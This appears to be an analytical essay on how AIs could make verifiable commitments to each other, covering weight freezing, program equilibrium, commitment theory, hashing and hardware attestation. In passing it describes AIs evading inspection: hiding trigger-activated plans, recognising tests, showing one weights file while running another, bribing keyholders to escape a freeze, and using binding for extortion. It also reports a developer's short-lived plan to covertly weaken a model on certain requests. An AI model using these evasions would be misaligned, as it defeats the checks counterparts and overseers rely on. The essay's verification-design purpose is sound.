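# Freezing and self-binding mechanisms that make an AI's inspected state predict its conduct

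## What an inspection of an AI shows and how its later conduct can differ

Freezing and self-binding mechanisms hold an AI to the state in which another party examined it. A freeze guarantees that a named part of the AI stays exactly as it was at the examination. Self-binding is broader and covers any case in which an agent deliberately removes some of its own future options, as a drinker does by handing over the car keys before a party. Both matter because AIs may come to make agreements, with people or with one another, that no court would enforce. An AI can let the other party inspect the mechanism that will produce its decisions, which a human negotiator cannot do. But software is easy to change, so the AI that was inspected may differ from the one that later has to carry out the agreement.

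The counterpart is the party, AI or human, that inspects an AI and relies on the result. The inspected state is everything about the AI that the counterpart examined at the time of the agreement. How much this state reveals about the AI's later conduct depends on what an AI consists of.

### The parts of an AI

Most present-day AIs are neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple connected units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that each connection has a strength, called its weight, and that a learning algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Training here means any process that changes the weights. This includes the first long run on enormous amounts of text, the shorter rounds of fine-tuning that adapt a model to a purpose, and any learning after release. Inference means using the network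 to turn input data into output, without changing the weights.

A model's input is its context, which is all the text and data it processes when it produces an output. The context usually holds standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt), the conversation so far and any documents the task requires. At inference, a model carries nothing over from one call to the next except through its context. Developers therefore give agents (systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps) a memory, a set of records stored outside the weights that software adds to later contexts.

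*From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, puts this into a formula. At each step the agent samples its action from a probability distribution, which depends on the weights, the standing instructions, the latest observation and the memories that the agent has retrieved for the occasion. The last three all belong to the context. But the word "samples" hides a source of random numbers, and the formula leaves out the machine that does the arithmetic. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, needed a fuller account, because they wanted customers to be able to check that a provider really runs the model it advertises. Their specification of a correct run covers the weights and the network's wiring plan, the numerical precision, the sampling settings, and the seed from which the program generates its random numbers. An AI's action is then a function of four things:

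action = f(weights, context, random numbers, machinery)

Machinery here means the chips, the software and the settings under which the model runs. The wiring plan counts with the weights.

A language model's output depends on its weights, its context, random numbers and the machinery that runs it. The model writes one token, a word or a piece of a word, at a time. From the weights and the context, the network computes a score for every candidate token. In the common sampling method that Karvonen and colleagues describe, the program adds random noise, scaled by a setting called the temperature, to each score and picks the token with the highest total. At temperature zero there is no noise, so the random numbers don't matter. The machinery still matters because chips round their results, and slightly different rounding can change which token has the highest score.

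### Two AIs in one data centre

Suppose that two AIs, A and B, share a data centre, each in control of half the machines. Either could gain by seizing the other's half, and each promises not to. B opens itself to inspection today. A reads B's weights, its standing instructions, its memory and the software that runs it, and finds nothing that would lead B to attack. A then takes the machines that had been guarding its half and puts them to productive work. Whether that was wise depends on what B does next month. (Game theorists study a tidier relative of this situation, agreements between programs that read each other's source code, which the researcher Caspar Oesterheld discusses in AXRP's *49* (2026), a podcast interview.)

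B may act otherwise than the inspection suggested in five ways, and a different mechanism answers each.

| How B comes to act otherwise | In the data centre | Mechanism meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights change | B learns from new data, or its owner fine-tunes it | Frozen weights; a ban on further training, or rules for permitted updates |
| Its context changes | New instructions or memories make a seizure look justified | Restrictions on context and memory |
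| Its execution varies | The same weights and context give a different output on another run | Deterministic execution, under which the same input always gives exactly the same output |
| A copy or successor acts instead | The inspected B keeps its promise while a second AI attacks on its behalf | Terms that cover copies and successors, and limits on what else B's machines run |
| A condition comes true that the inspection did not try | B was always going to attack once A lowered its guard | Wider testing before the agreement; a freeze does not help |

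A tripwire backs up all five. It is a measurement with a threshold and a consequence that the parties fix in advance. It ends the agreement if B drifts, meaning that B's conduct or goals move away from its inspected state.

Changes to weights are routine. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, developers often keep fine-tuning a model after its release to fix problems and keep it up to date. Some experimental agents also rewrite part of their own weights as they work. The agent in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) has fixed base weights and a small set of additional weights that it updates during a task. It acts at every step on the sum of the two. If B were an agent of this kind, A could confirm that the base weights were unchanged, but B could still act differently from hour to hour as its additional weights changed.

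Such agents remain the exception. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), most deployed agents keep their memory in outside stores that people can inspect, because knowledge in the weights is hard to audit, hard to delete and expensive to update. *Memento-Skills* (2026) likewise says that agents with fixed weights are common because constant retraining is expensive and complex. Freezing B's weights, at least between releases, would therefore require little more of B than what many agents already do to save money and effort.

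Freezing B's weights would also leave a lot of room for its conduct to change. *Memento-Skills* concludes that if the weights are fixed, all adaptation has to come through the input. Its agent retrieves a stored skill, applies it, and revises its skill library based on the result, so changes in its memory change how it acts even though its weights stay the same. Other parties could also change B's input. Developers have extensive control over what an AI sees and believes, as Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) points out, and anyone with that control could feed B a false report that A has already attacked.

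A commercial case from the spring of 2026 illustrates how conduct can change while a model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a wave of complaints about the company's programming agent to three changes in the software around its Claude models. In early March the company lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons. Later that month it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug made the software clear it again on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its course. In April the company added a system prompt instruction that capped the length of the model's messages, and a later test found that this reduced performance on one evaluation by 3 per cent. Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce what users were reporting,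 and the bug took over a week to track down. The case concerns the quality of work, and forgetfulness does not imply a wish to break promises. Still, the developer struggled to see what had happened despite having full access, which A would lack when watching B from outside.

A smaller problem is that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change the total, and on a busy server that order depends on how many other requests the chips are handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large model received one input 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different outputs. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which develops cryptographic proofs of inference, only 16 of 20 repeated runs of a fixed model on a fixed input matched the original token for token. Rounding errors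 are unlikely to make a peaceful B aggressive, but they can hide tampering, because when B's output differs from what A computed, A cannot easily tell which of the two is the cause.

When an AI can have copies and successors, the first difficulty is identifying who made the promise. Forethought, a research organisation that drafted a policy for companies that want to make credible offers to their AIs, acknowledges that the relevant individual might be the weights, one instance with a particular prompt, or a larger system of many instances. If only the inspected instance is bound, another instance of the same weights is free to attack. A would want proof that no other code is running, which is harder to supply than proof that particular code is running.

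The remaining possibility is a conditional plan, a disposition already present at inspection that shows only when some condition is met. Because the condition reaches B through its context, acting on such a plan can look from outside just like B changing its mind because of new information. But A could in principle have found the plan during the inspection. Staged tests may not reveal it, because the staging itself may keep the plan hidden. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real deployment, which could allow dangerous capabilities to go undetected.

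### Unchanged, understood and predictable

Calling an AI "verified" can conflate three claims, of which freezing secures only the first. The first is that the AI's state is unchanged, meaning that the weights, and whatever else the agreement covers, are bit for bit what the counterpart examined. The second is that the counterpart understands the state, meaning that it knows what the state disposes the AI to do and why. The third is that the AI's conduct is predictable in the situations that will actually arise.

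*Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) notes that a network's weights and wiring plan together fully specify how it behaves on every possible input. But an inspector may not be able to extract that specification, so A may hold a perfect copy of B and have no idea what B wants. Even if A understands what B wants, it may fail to predict what B will do. A might know for certain that B cares above all about keeping its own services running, yet not foresee the power failure that makes A's half of the building the only place to run them. If A knows exactly what input B will receive, however, it can predict B's response without understanding B by running its copy on that input.

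The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, still described the inner workings of models as poorly understood. Experiments from the following autumn give more reason to think a counterpart can learn something from a model's weights, though most of them concern very small networks. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of small trained networks and asked what each had learned to do. Given 17,253 numbers and no tools, Astra identified a network that plays the video game Breakout.

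*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the core of that study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, fixing the grading rules in advance and adding untrained networks as a control. Claude recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained and named three of four Atari games. The test most relevant to A, and about the closest these experiments come to reading a goal, used pairs of small language models, one trained to be honest and the other to be sycophantic (to tell users what they want to hear). Claude identified the sycophantic model from the weights in all six attempts, whereas Astra had failed in all four of its attempts. But some of Claude's answers were plainly guesses. Asked which language three text models had learned, it answered "English" in all 15 runs, although one model had trained on Python code and another on Japanese in Latin letters.

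Hidden conditions on a network's behaviour are harder to detect. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to answer questions about the weights of other networks. They then tested it on backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. The model had seen no backdoors in training. Given one network with a backdoor and one without, it rated the backdoored one as more suspicious 93 per cent of the time for the simplest type of backdoor, and 81 per cent of the time across four types, some of them built to evade detection. The networks had only about 2,000 weights each, and Kabra and colleagues call scaling to realistic sizes the main open problem. They also acknowledge that the model detects statistical traces of a backdoor rather than the mechanism behind it.

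A reader this fallible would still be useful to A. At one setting it caught 94 per cent of the networks with the simplest backdoor and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the clean ones. If 50 out of every 1,000 AIs in B's position planned to attack, and A's reader did equally well on them, it would pass 760 of the 950 honest AIs and only 3 of the 50 dishonest ones. A clean result would therefore cut the chance that B has such a plan from 5 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. False alarms would be more common than missed plans, and roughly four in five of the flagged AIs would be innocent. But A could rely on a clean result only while the system that acts is still the one it inspected.

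Even if A can read B's goals from B's weights to some useful degree, A needs more before it can safely lower its guard. The first two questions are how a running system can prove what code it is running now and what code it will run in the future. For a neural network, "code" has to include the weights, since the program around them may be quite short and would look much the same whether B is peaceful or treacherous.

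What B's machines are running now is a physical fact, and A can gather evidence of it, for instance by attaching its own instruments to the machines and copying their memory. The risk is that B shows A one file and runs another. No measurement made today can settle what the machines will run next month, because that depends on choices that B and its owner have yet to make. A needs grounds for believing that they can no longer make those choices, and B needs a reason to give them up.

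## Why an AI would bind itself and what makes the binding credible

Once frozen, B cannot learn from later mistakes or take up new opportunities, and having more options is usually better than having fewer. The philosopher Jon Elster starts from that point in *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), then discusses the exceptions. People sometimes restrict their own choices to guard against passion, a change in what they want, or time-inconsistency, the habit of making a plan and dropping it when the time comes to act. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

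Elster writes that people bind themselves by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, delaying it, or keeping themselves from learning that it exists. An AI could use all of these methods. For example, freezing its weights removes an option, a waiting period delays an update, and limiting its context keeps it from learning about a tempting option. B might want some of these restrictions for its own sake, since its owner could otherwise retrain it to stop caring about what it cares about now.

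But B's main reason for binding itself is to influence A. Elster calls this strategic precommitment in a later article, *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (2003), and distinguishes it from the nonstrategic kind. The economist Thomas Schelling gives a simple case in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, the seller knows it, and the buyer would like to pay $16,000. The seller would not believe him if he merely announced that he would go no higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has gained by making one of his own options worse, but Schelling adds that the bet would be a needless loss of flexibility if the seller could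 not see and understand it.

B wants to reassure A rather than pressure it, so it needs to make a promise. Schelling's example is the legal right of corporations to be sued, which helps them borrow because few people would lend to a company whose debts no court could enforce. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, and a prisoner who would gladly promise to keep quiet. Neither can find a way to make the promise binding, because the prisoner will have every reason to talk once he is free. An AI that cannot bind itself is in much the same position as the prisoner, because it may sincerely intend to keep an agreement and still fail to get one.

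B could also use the same power for extortion, by binding itself to wreck the building unless A handed over some machines. But inspection probably helps promises more than threats, because A has good reason to verify a promise it hopes to rely on, while the target of a threat may be better off not looking. Schelling notes that people can sometimes deter a threat by making themselves unavailable to receive it.

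### Changing a goal to win a deal

An AI could change what it wants instead of giving up actions, but there is a general reason to expect it to resist. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that almost any intelligent agent has reason to preserve its final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. If B's final goal is to keep its services running, it should expect a future B that wants something else to do worse at this.

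One exception Bostrom allows is social signalling. When others can perceive an agent's goals, the agent may lose good deals because potential partners cannot trust it to do its part. It might then adopt a new final goal of honouring its earlier commitments and let others verify the change. Agents that can modify their goals flexibly and transparently could use this ability to enforce deals among themselves.

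B has reason to make the change given its present goals, because a B that keeps its promises can make agreements that serve those goals. After the change, B wants to honour the agreement for its own sake. Agents generally have reason to preserve their final goals, and this now benefits A, because it gives B reason to resist any later alteration that would lead it to break its word.

The argument works only if the new goal outweighs the old ones when they conflict. If B cares a little about promises and a great deal about its services, it might still seize A's half of the building during a power failure. B's reluctance to change also doesn't prevent its owner from retraining it. And A would have to confirm that B has the new goal, which means reading a final goal out of a neural network. Experiments have so far approached this only with small models. A freeze requires less, because it leaves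 B's goals alone and takes away the means of changing them.

### Program equilibrium

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows what two AIs could achieve in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each could read the other perfectly. In this game, each of two players can cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. For A and B, cooperating means leaving the other's machines alone and standing down the guard. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. They play once, so neither can reward or punish the other afterwards. Under the usual analysis, both defect and get 1.

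In Tennenholtz's version, the players no longer choose a move. Each submits a program, and a shared computer runs them both. (One of his own examples has two programmers deciding whether to open their disk space to public use.) The programs can read each other, because a program is a file as well as a set of instructions, an idea that goes back to John von Neumann's work on the first computers. The program that Tennenholtz proposes amounts to one line:

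> If the other player's program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect.

The proof that this produces cooperation is short.

1. If A and B both submit the program, the two texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3.
2. If A submits anything else, the texts differ, and B's program defects.
3. Against a defecting B, A gets 1 if its own program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are worse than 3.
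4. The same reasoning holds for B. Neither can gain by changing its program alone, which is what makes the pair a program equilibrium.

A second theorem extends the result to any game with finitely many players and strategies. Programs of this type can support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. The players can have different duties, because a single text can contain instructions for every role and each copy carries out its own player's part.

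These rules allow cooperation but don't guarantee it. If A expects B to submit a program that always defects, A can do no better than to submit one too. The comparison is also brittle, because it doesn't match two programs that make all the same decisions but are worded differently. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) avoids this problem by building on later programs that respond to what the other program decides instead of to its exact text.

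The most important premise for A and B is that the program a player submits is the program that runs. The shared computer guarantees this, so the premise is easy to miss. Without it, B could submit the agreed program, let the comparison succeed, and then swap in a program that defects. A's program would cooperate because the submitted programs matched, leaving A with 0 and B with 5. Foreseeing this, A would defect from the start, and both would be back at 1. The theorem assumes a freeze, so it cannot show that one is possible. In the data centre, B's program runs on B's own machines, so something else has to prevent the swap. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) finds the same dependence in learning algorithms that use an opponent's parameters, because an agent using one needs verifiable proof that its opponent is running the parameters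 it reported.

### What a freeze is worth

No real freeze will be as reliable as the theorem's shared computer. Let q be the chance that B acts as inspected. If A makes the deal, it gets 3 when B acts as inspected and 0 when B betrays it, an average of 3q. Without a deal, A gets 1. A should therefore make the deal only if q is above one third.

Say that q is 0.2 without a freeze and 0.9 with one. At 0.2 the deal would be worth 0.6, so A declines and gets 1. At 0.9 the deal is worth 2.7. The freeze has improved A's position by 1.7, and it is worth any cost to A below that amount. Multiplying 3 by the increase in q would give 2.1, which is too much, because A was always free to turn down the bad deal. In general,

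value of the freeze to A = max(1, 3q after) − max(1, 3q before)

A freeze that raised q from 0.2 to 0.3 would be worth nothing, since A would still decline, while one that raised it from 0.5 to 0.9 would be worth 1.2. Freezing is therefore most valuable when trust is too low for any agreement and the freeze raises it enough to permit one.

If B's payoffs mirror A's, B also gains from binding itself. It gets 3 instead of 1 by keeping the agreement, so it could give up to 2 to bind itself. B would do even better if A trusted it while it stayed free to attack, but A has no reason to offer that.

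The threshold depends heavily on how bad betrayal would be. If A stood to lose the whole data centre, at a payoff of −20, it would need 3q − 20(1 − q) to exceed 1, which requires q to be above about 0.91. A freeze that gives a q of 0.9 would fall just short, so when the stakes are this high, a small weakness in the freeze can decide whether there is a deal.

For the binding to raise q, and for A to know that it has, A must be able to observe the binding, B must be unable to undo it alone, and the binding must cover the acts by which B could do harm.

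### Imperfect observation

A's view of B will contain errors, and in theory even small ones can be ruinous. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) reports an experiment with a game that illustrates the reasoning. A leader chooses S or C, then a follower receives a signal of that choice and also chooses S or C. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
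|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader plays C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower does best by matching the leader. With a perfect signal, the leader therefore plays S, the follower matches, and the leader gets 4.80. With no signal, the leader is 1.60 better off playing C whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays C too, so the leader gets 3.20. The leader therefore gains 1.60 by being able to commit visibly to S.

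Now suppose the signal is wrong one time in a hundred. A follower who is certain that the leader has played S will treat a signal of C as an error and play S anyway. The leader can then play C without changing the follower's response and get 6.40, so it cannot be an equilibrium for the leader to play S with certainty. In the only equilibrium where neither player randomises, both play C, as they would if the follower saw nothing. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first mover's advantage.

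In reply, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) showed in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this result depends on excluding randomised strategies. If the players may randomise, Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium close to the original commitment outcome when the noise is small. With 1 per cent noise, the leader plays S 99 per cent of the time. A signal of C is then as likely to be true as false, and the follower responds to it by playing C about half the time, which is just enough to remove the leader's gain from playing C instead of S. The leader's average payoff is about 4.78 with 1 per cent noise and 4.60 with 10 per cent, so most of the value of commitment remains. For games with several leaders and followers, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) likewise found in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that small noise nearly always leaves at least one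 noise-free outcome approximately intact.

Huck and Müller's experiment supports the reply. Twenty leaders and 20 followers played five rounds at each noise level (the chance that a signal would be false), facing a new opponent each time. At 1 per cent, the number of leaders who chose S rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. At 10 per cent it started at 7, which seemed to support Bagwell, but by the last round it had reached 14, the same as in the group with perfect signals. Experienced players evidently kept treating the signal as informative.

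Unlike chips drawn from an urn, B might arrange for A's errors to fall where they suit B, so an error rate that A measured under innocent conditions could understate the danger. The theory also implies that B loses its reason to stay frozen if A is so confident in the freeze that it would dismiss any failed check as a glitch. This could easily happen with neural networks, because A could blame rounding differences for any mismatch between B's output and A's own calculation. A therefore has to be willing to act on a bad result some of the time, even though some bad results will be false alarms.

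The cost of checking creates a similar difficulty. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if the follower has to pay even a small cost to observe the leader, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if observation were impossible. A follower who is already sure what the leader did will not pay to check, and a leader whom nobody checks has no reason to commit. Commitment regains its value when the players are less than perfectly rational, as real players are. A and B could sensibly make the check automatic or have B pay for it, so that A never has to decide whether checking is worthwhile. In Tennenholtz's game the check is automatic because the comparison is part of the program.

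B may also have good reasons to keep A from looking. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two countries close to war over a territory. One could avoid the war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but they would also discover a weak point that the other country could use for a sneak attack, so it refuses and the war happens. A might likewise learn from B's weights both that B is peaceful and how to trick it. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side commit through a device that discloses private information only to counterparts using the agreed device, so that a party that has not accepted the terms learns nothing it could exploit.

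### Renegotiation

In Schelling's house sale, the seller can undo the buyer's binding by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, while threatening to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses. The third party would collect nothing from that sale, so it has every reason to accept, and the bargaining then starts again. To prevent this, Schelling considers having the buyer bet with so many people that rounding them all up would cost too much, or with an institution whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating.

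The freeze is a promise to A, so there is little harm in letting A release B from it. If both come to prefer different terms, they should be able to change them. The danger is that somebody else releases B. Suppose unfreezing B takes a digital key held by the company that made its chips. With the payoffs used above, betrayal gives B 5 and keeping the agreement gives it 3, so B could offer the company up to 2 for the key. B could buy its release if the company expected to lose less than that from being found out. If ten keyholders all had to consent, B could offer each only 0.2 on average.

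Sun and colleagues raise a related worry about trusted mediators that vouch for agents wanting to keep their parameters private. A mediator can profit by taking bribes to misreport, since no single agent can prove the fraud. The simplest protection is for A to hold one of the keys itself. A could then demand payment whenever B needed an urgent repair, but this is a smaller problem.

"Alone" also has to include B's owner. An owner who has kept a private way to load new weights can undo the agreement without consulting B, even if B does not want to be unfrozen.

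### The acts that the binding covers

Even a visible and permanent binding can leave B free to do what A fears. Tennenholtz notes that the computer in his game only determines which action each program selects and need not carry out that action. B's frozen program might select "cooperate" while other software on B's machines attacked. B could also have started something before the inspection, such as a scheduled job in another building, that needs no further decision from B.

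Partial coverage may still be worth having. In *The Limits of Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier study leaders who can commit only to some range of actions and remain free to choose within it. When the available ranges divide the leader's options into neighbouring intervals, the leader's payoff lies between what it would get with full commitment and with none. If B could bind itself to use at most a certain share of the building's power, for example, A would know the limit of B's activity but not what B would do within it. Whether that reassured A would depend on how much power an attack required.

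Schelling observes that when the parties cannot specify the harmful act, or could not detect it, the terms of a bargain may have to refer to something else that both sides can see. Someone who buys a vote in a secret ballot, for example, can make payment conditional on the candidate winning. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness. The equivalent in the data centre would be to cut the cables between A's half and B's. A could check that with little knowledge of B's mind, though both would also lose any useful traffic the cables carried.

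### Binding an AI that is hard to read

Tennenholtz's program is short enough to understand at a glance. Present-day AIs are produced by training, and two of them might find each other as opaque as we find human brains. They could even be worse than people at establishing trust, because humans share an evolutionary history that prepared them to deal with one another, while AIs from different developers may have little in common. DiGiovanni and Clifton treat extreme transparency as an upper bound on what advanced agents could achieve, and wrote in 2023 that it was out of reach for current systems.

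A would have all of B's weights and could run the network as often as it liked. That is more than biologists had for the worm *C. elegans*, which pessimists can cite because biologists still couldn't simulate its 302 neurons years after mapping them. The biologists knew which neurons were connected but not how strong the connections were.

If reading B directly turns out to be too hard, there are other routes to a credible commitment. Each has its own weakness.

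| Route | How it could make B's promise believable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign | B rebuilds itself in a simpler or more modular form that A can read | It may cost B ability, and B could plant something elsewhere beforehand |
| Stronger arbitrator | A and B jointly build a far more capable system that judges whether each is sincere | It is expensive, and has to keep growing as A and B do |
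| Chain of trust | A third AI that can read both vouches for each to the other | There may be no such AI |
| Automatic device | A simple mechanism acts on fixed triggers, with no judgement by B | It cannot represent complex terms, and a false trigger can be disastrous |
| Delegation | B hands the matter to an agent with different incentives | A then has to verify the agent |
| Reputation | B keeps small promises so that others will trust it later | Honesty at low stakes says little about conduct when the winner takes everything |
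| Values | B cares about keeping its word | A needs evidence of this from B's structure or history |

Reputation is a particularly poor way to hold A and B to their agreements. If B could win the whole data centre in one move, it might have no later dealings in which its reputation would matter. The threat of punishment after a breach is weaker for the same reason. An arbitrator would work better, but only if A and B gained enough from their agreements to make up for the resources spent building and running it.

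Delegation becomes more promising when combined with a freeze. B can commit to letting only one particular network make the decisions that concern A, perhaps by recording the commitment on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite. A then no longer has to understand everything about B or worry about how the rest of B changes. A can copy that network and test it in many invented situations, including ones in which betraying A would benefit B. Schelling describes a human version, in which a negotiator sends an agent with instructions that nobody can change before the deadline.

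A network with a single job could also be fairly small and so easier to read. But guarding a data centre takes judgement. The network would have to distinguish a real attack from a false report, and a network capable of that might be nearly as hard to read as B. B would also control much of the network's input. If the network is simple enough for A to test well, the safest use for it would be narrow decisions, such as whether to open a connection between the two halves of the building.

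## Frozen weights and proof that the inspected file is the one running

A can copy B's network and test the copy for as long as it likes, but the results apply to B only while the same network makes B's decisions. Freezing the weights should guarantee this, but "the weights" can mean several things, and B could freeze one of them while another changed.

The stored file is the copy of the weights on disk. Developers often quantise these weights, which means rounding each one to a few bits to save space. When a server starts the model, it loads the weights from the file into the memory of its chips, sometimes after converting them to another numerical format. The chips use these loaded weights to run the model. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that adjusts a model without replacing the original ones. The surrounding software includes the program that loads the file and does the arithmetic,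 the sampling settings, and the code that assembles the context and chooses a server for each request.

### A model's name does not identify its state

Customers of AI companies usually know a model only by its name. In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) traces the problem to three bugs in the systems that serve the models.

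The first bug, on 5 August, sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a much longer context. A routine change in load balancing on 29 August made this worse, and in the worst hour 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Users who landed on a wrong server were likely to return to it, so some people had a far worse experience than others. On 25 August a faulty setting on one type of chip began to give high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, so an answer to an English question might contain a Thai word. New code released the same day exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. This fault sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration, depending on factors such as which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were on.

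Anthropic blames infrastructure alone, so there is no reason to think the weights changed. Yet two people who asked for the same model on the same day could get systems that behaved differently. Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

The weights also stayed the same when Claude Code's quality declined in the spring of 2026, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) confirms. Anthropic adds that an unrelated change to how the program displayed the model's reasoning hid the bug in most sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version that customers had.

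Both of those cases were accidents, but in June 2026 Anthropic announced a deliberate change to a model's behaviour. In the system card for Claude Fable 5, which describes the model and its safeguards, the company said it would, without telling the user, make the model less effective on requests that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. Anthropic estimated in the same passage, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The company reversed the policy within 48 hours, after an immediate outcry described in Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

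The system card listed three methods the company could use: modifying the prompt, applying steering vectors (numbers that software adds to a network's internal signals while it runs), and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which typically trains an adapter. None of them requires changing the stored file, so a customer who had somehow verified that file would have found it intact.

### What a hash fixes

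A hash is a better identifier than a name. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. A can hash its own copy of B's weights on the day of the inspection and keep only the hash. If a file has the same hash a month later, it is for all practical purposes the same file.

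Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, require two properties of their hash function. Nobody should be able to work backwards from a hash to a file that produces it, or to find two files with the same hash. A depends on the second property because without it, B could prepare a peaceful network and a treacherous one with matching hashes, show A the first and run the second. With a sound 256-bit function, finding such a pair would take around 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, which no computer could complete.

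A hash is also stricter than A needs, because it changes if somebody saves the same weights in a different order, even though the model would behave the same. Imamura (2026) also points out in *Attestable Audit* that a hash identifies a file without guaranteeing anything about what the file does.

More seriously, a hash doesn't show what a machine has loaded. B can keep the peaceful file on a spare disk and hash it whenever A asks, while its other machines run something else. A needs evidence that comes from the running machine and that B cannot fake.

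Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, call the missing property computational integrity, meaning assurance that the claimed program produced the output. They describe three kinds of system that can provide it: special hardware, cryptographic proofs, and blockchains, where many computers have to agree on a result. Cryptographic proofs don't require trusting a chip, but Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, judged that they still require too much computation for models with tens of billions of weights. If B's execution is repeatable, A could also re-run B's network on its own machines and compare outputs. For a large model in constant use, special hardware is currently the most practical way to show which program is running.

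### Attestation step by step

The hardware in question is a trusted execution environment, a protected region of a computer that even the machine's own operating system cannot read or alter. Attestation is a signed statement by this hardware about which software and data it has loaded. Imamura, Bicakci and Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe much the same procedure, which would work like this for A and B:

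1. A and B agree on the program that will run B's network. A reads the source code, builds the program itself and computes the hash that the finished program should have.
2. B's machine loads the program into the protected region. The hardware hashes the program as it loads, and this hash is called the measurement.
3. The program reads B's weights into the protected region and hashes them.
4. A sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
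5. The program asks the hardware for a report. The hardware puts the measurement, the hash of the weights and the nonce into one document and signs it with a key that software cannot extract.
6. A checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker's certificate, that the measurement is the one it computed in step 1, and that the nonce is the one it just sent. It then compares the hash of the weights with its own.

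The nonce prevents B from replaying an old report. The basic measurement covers only what was in the protected region at launch, and a large weights file usually arrives afterwards, so the weights need a separate step. The hardware attests to the program, which in turn attests to the weights by hashing them. A can trust the hash because A has read the code that computes it.

B might also load something after the report. Imamura describes a part of Linux that hashes files as software opens them and records each hash in a register that it can add entries to but not remove them from. If B loaded an adapter after the first report, the next one would show it. The system hashes only the files its policy covers, so A has to check the policy as well.

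Large networks run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover them too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works with current chips from Intel and NVIDIA. The main processor and the GPU each produce a signed report, the connections between chips are encrypted, and the GPU releases the keys for its connection only after the reports pass verification.

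Jin and colleagues tested how well attestation catches tampering. They placed a safety filter for AI agents inside a protected region on Amazon's cloud, then changed a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, one byte of the signed report in 100, and the agent's answer in another 100. Verification detected the change in all 210 trials.

These tests checked only what the report covers. In the same system, the developer's agent enters the protected region after the measurement and stays private. The language model runs outside the region, and the program calls it over the internet. The report can show that the program sent its question to a particular company's service, but not which weights produced the reply. If B used this design, A could receive a valid report about a program that passed every decision to an unknown neural network.

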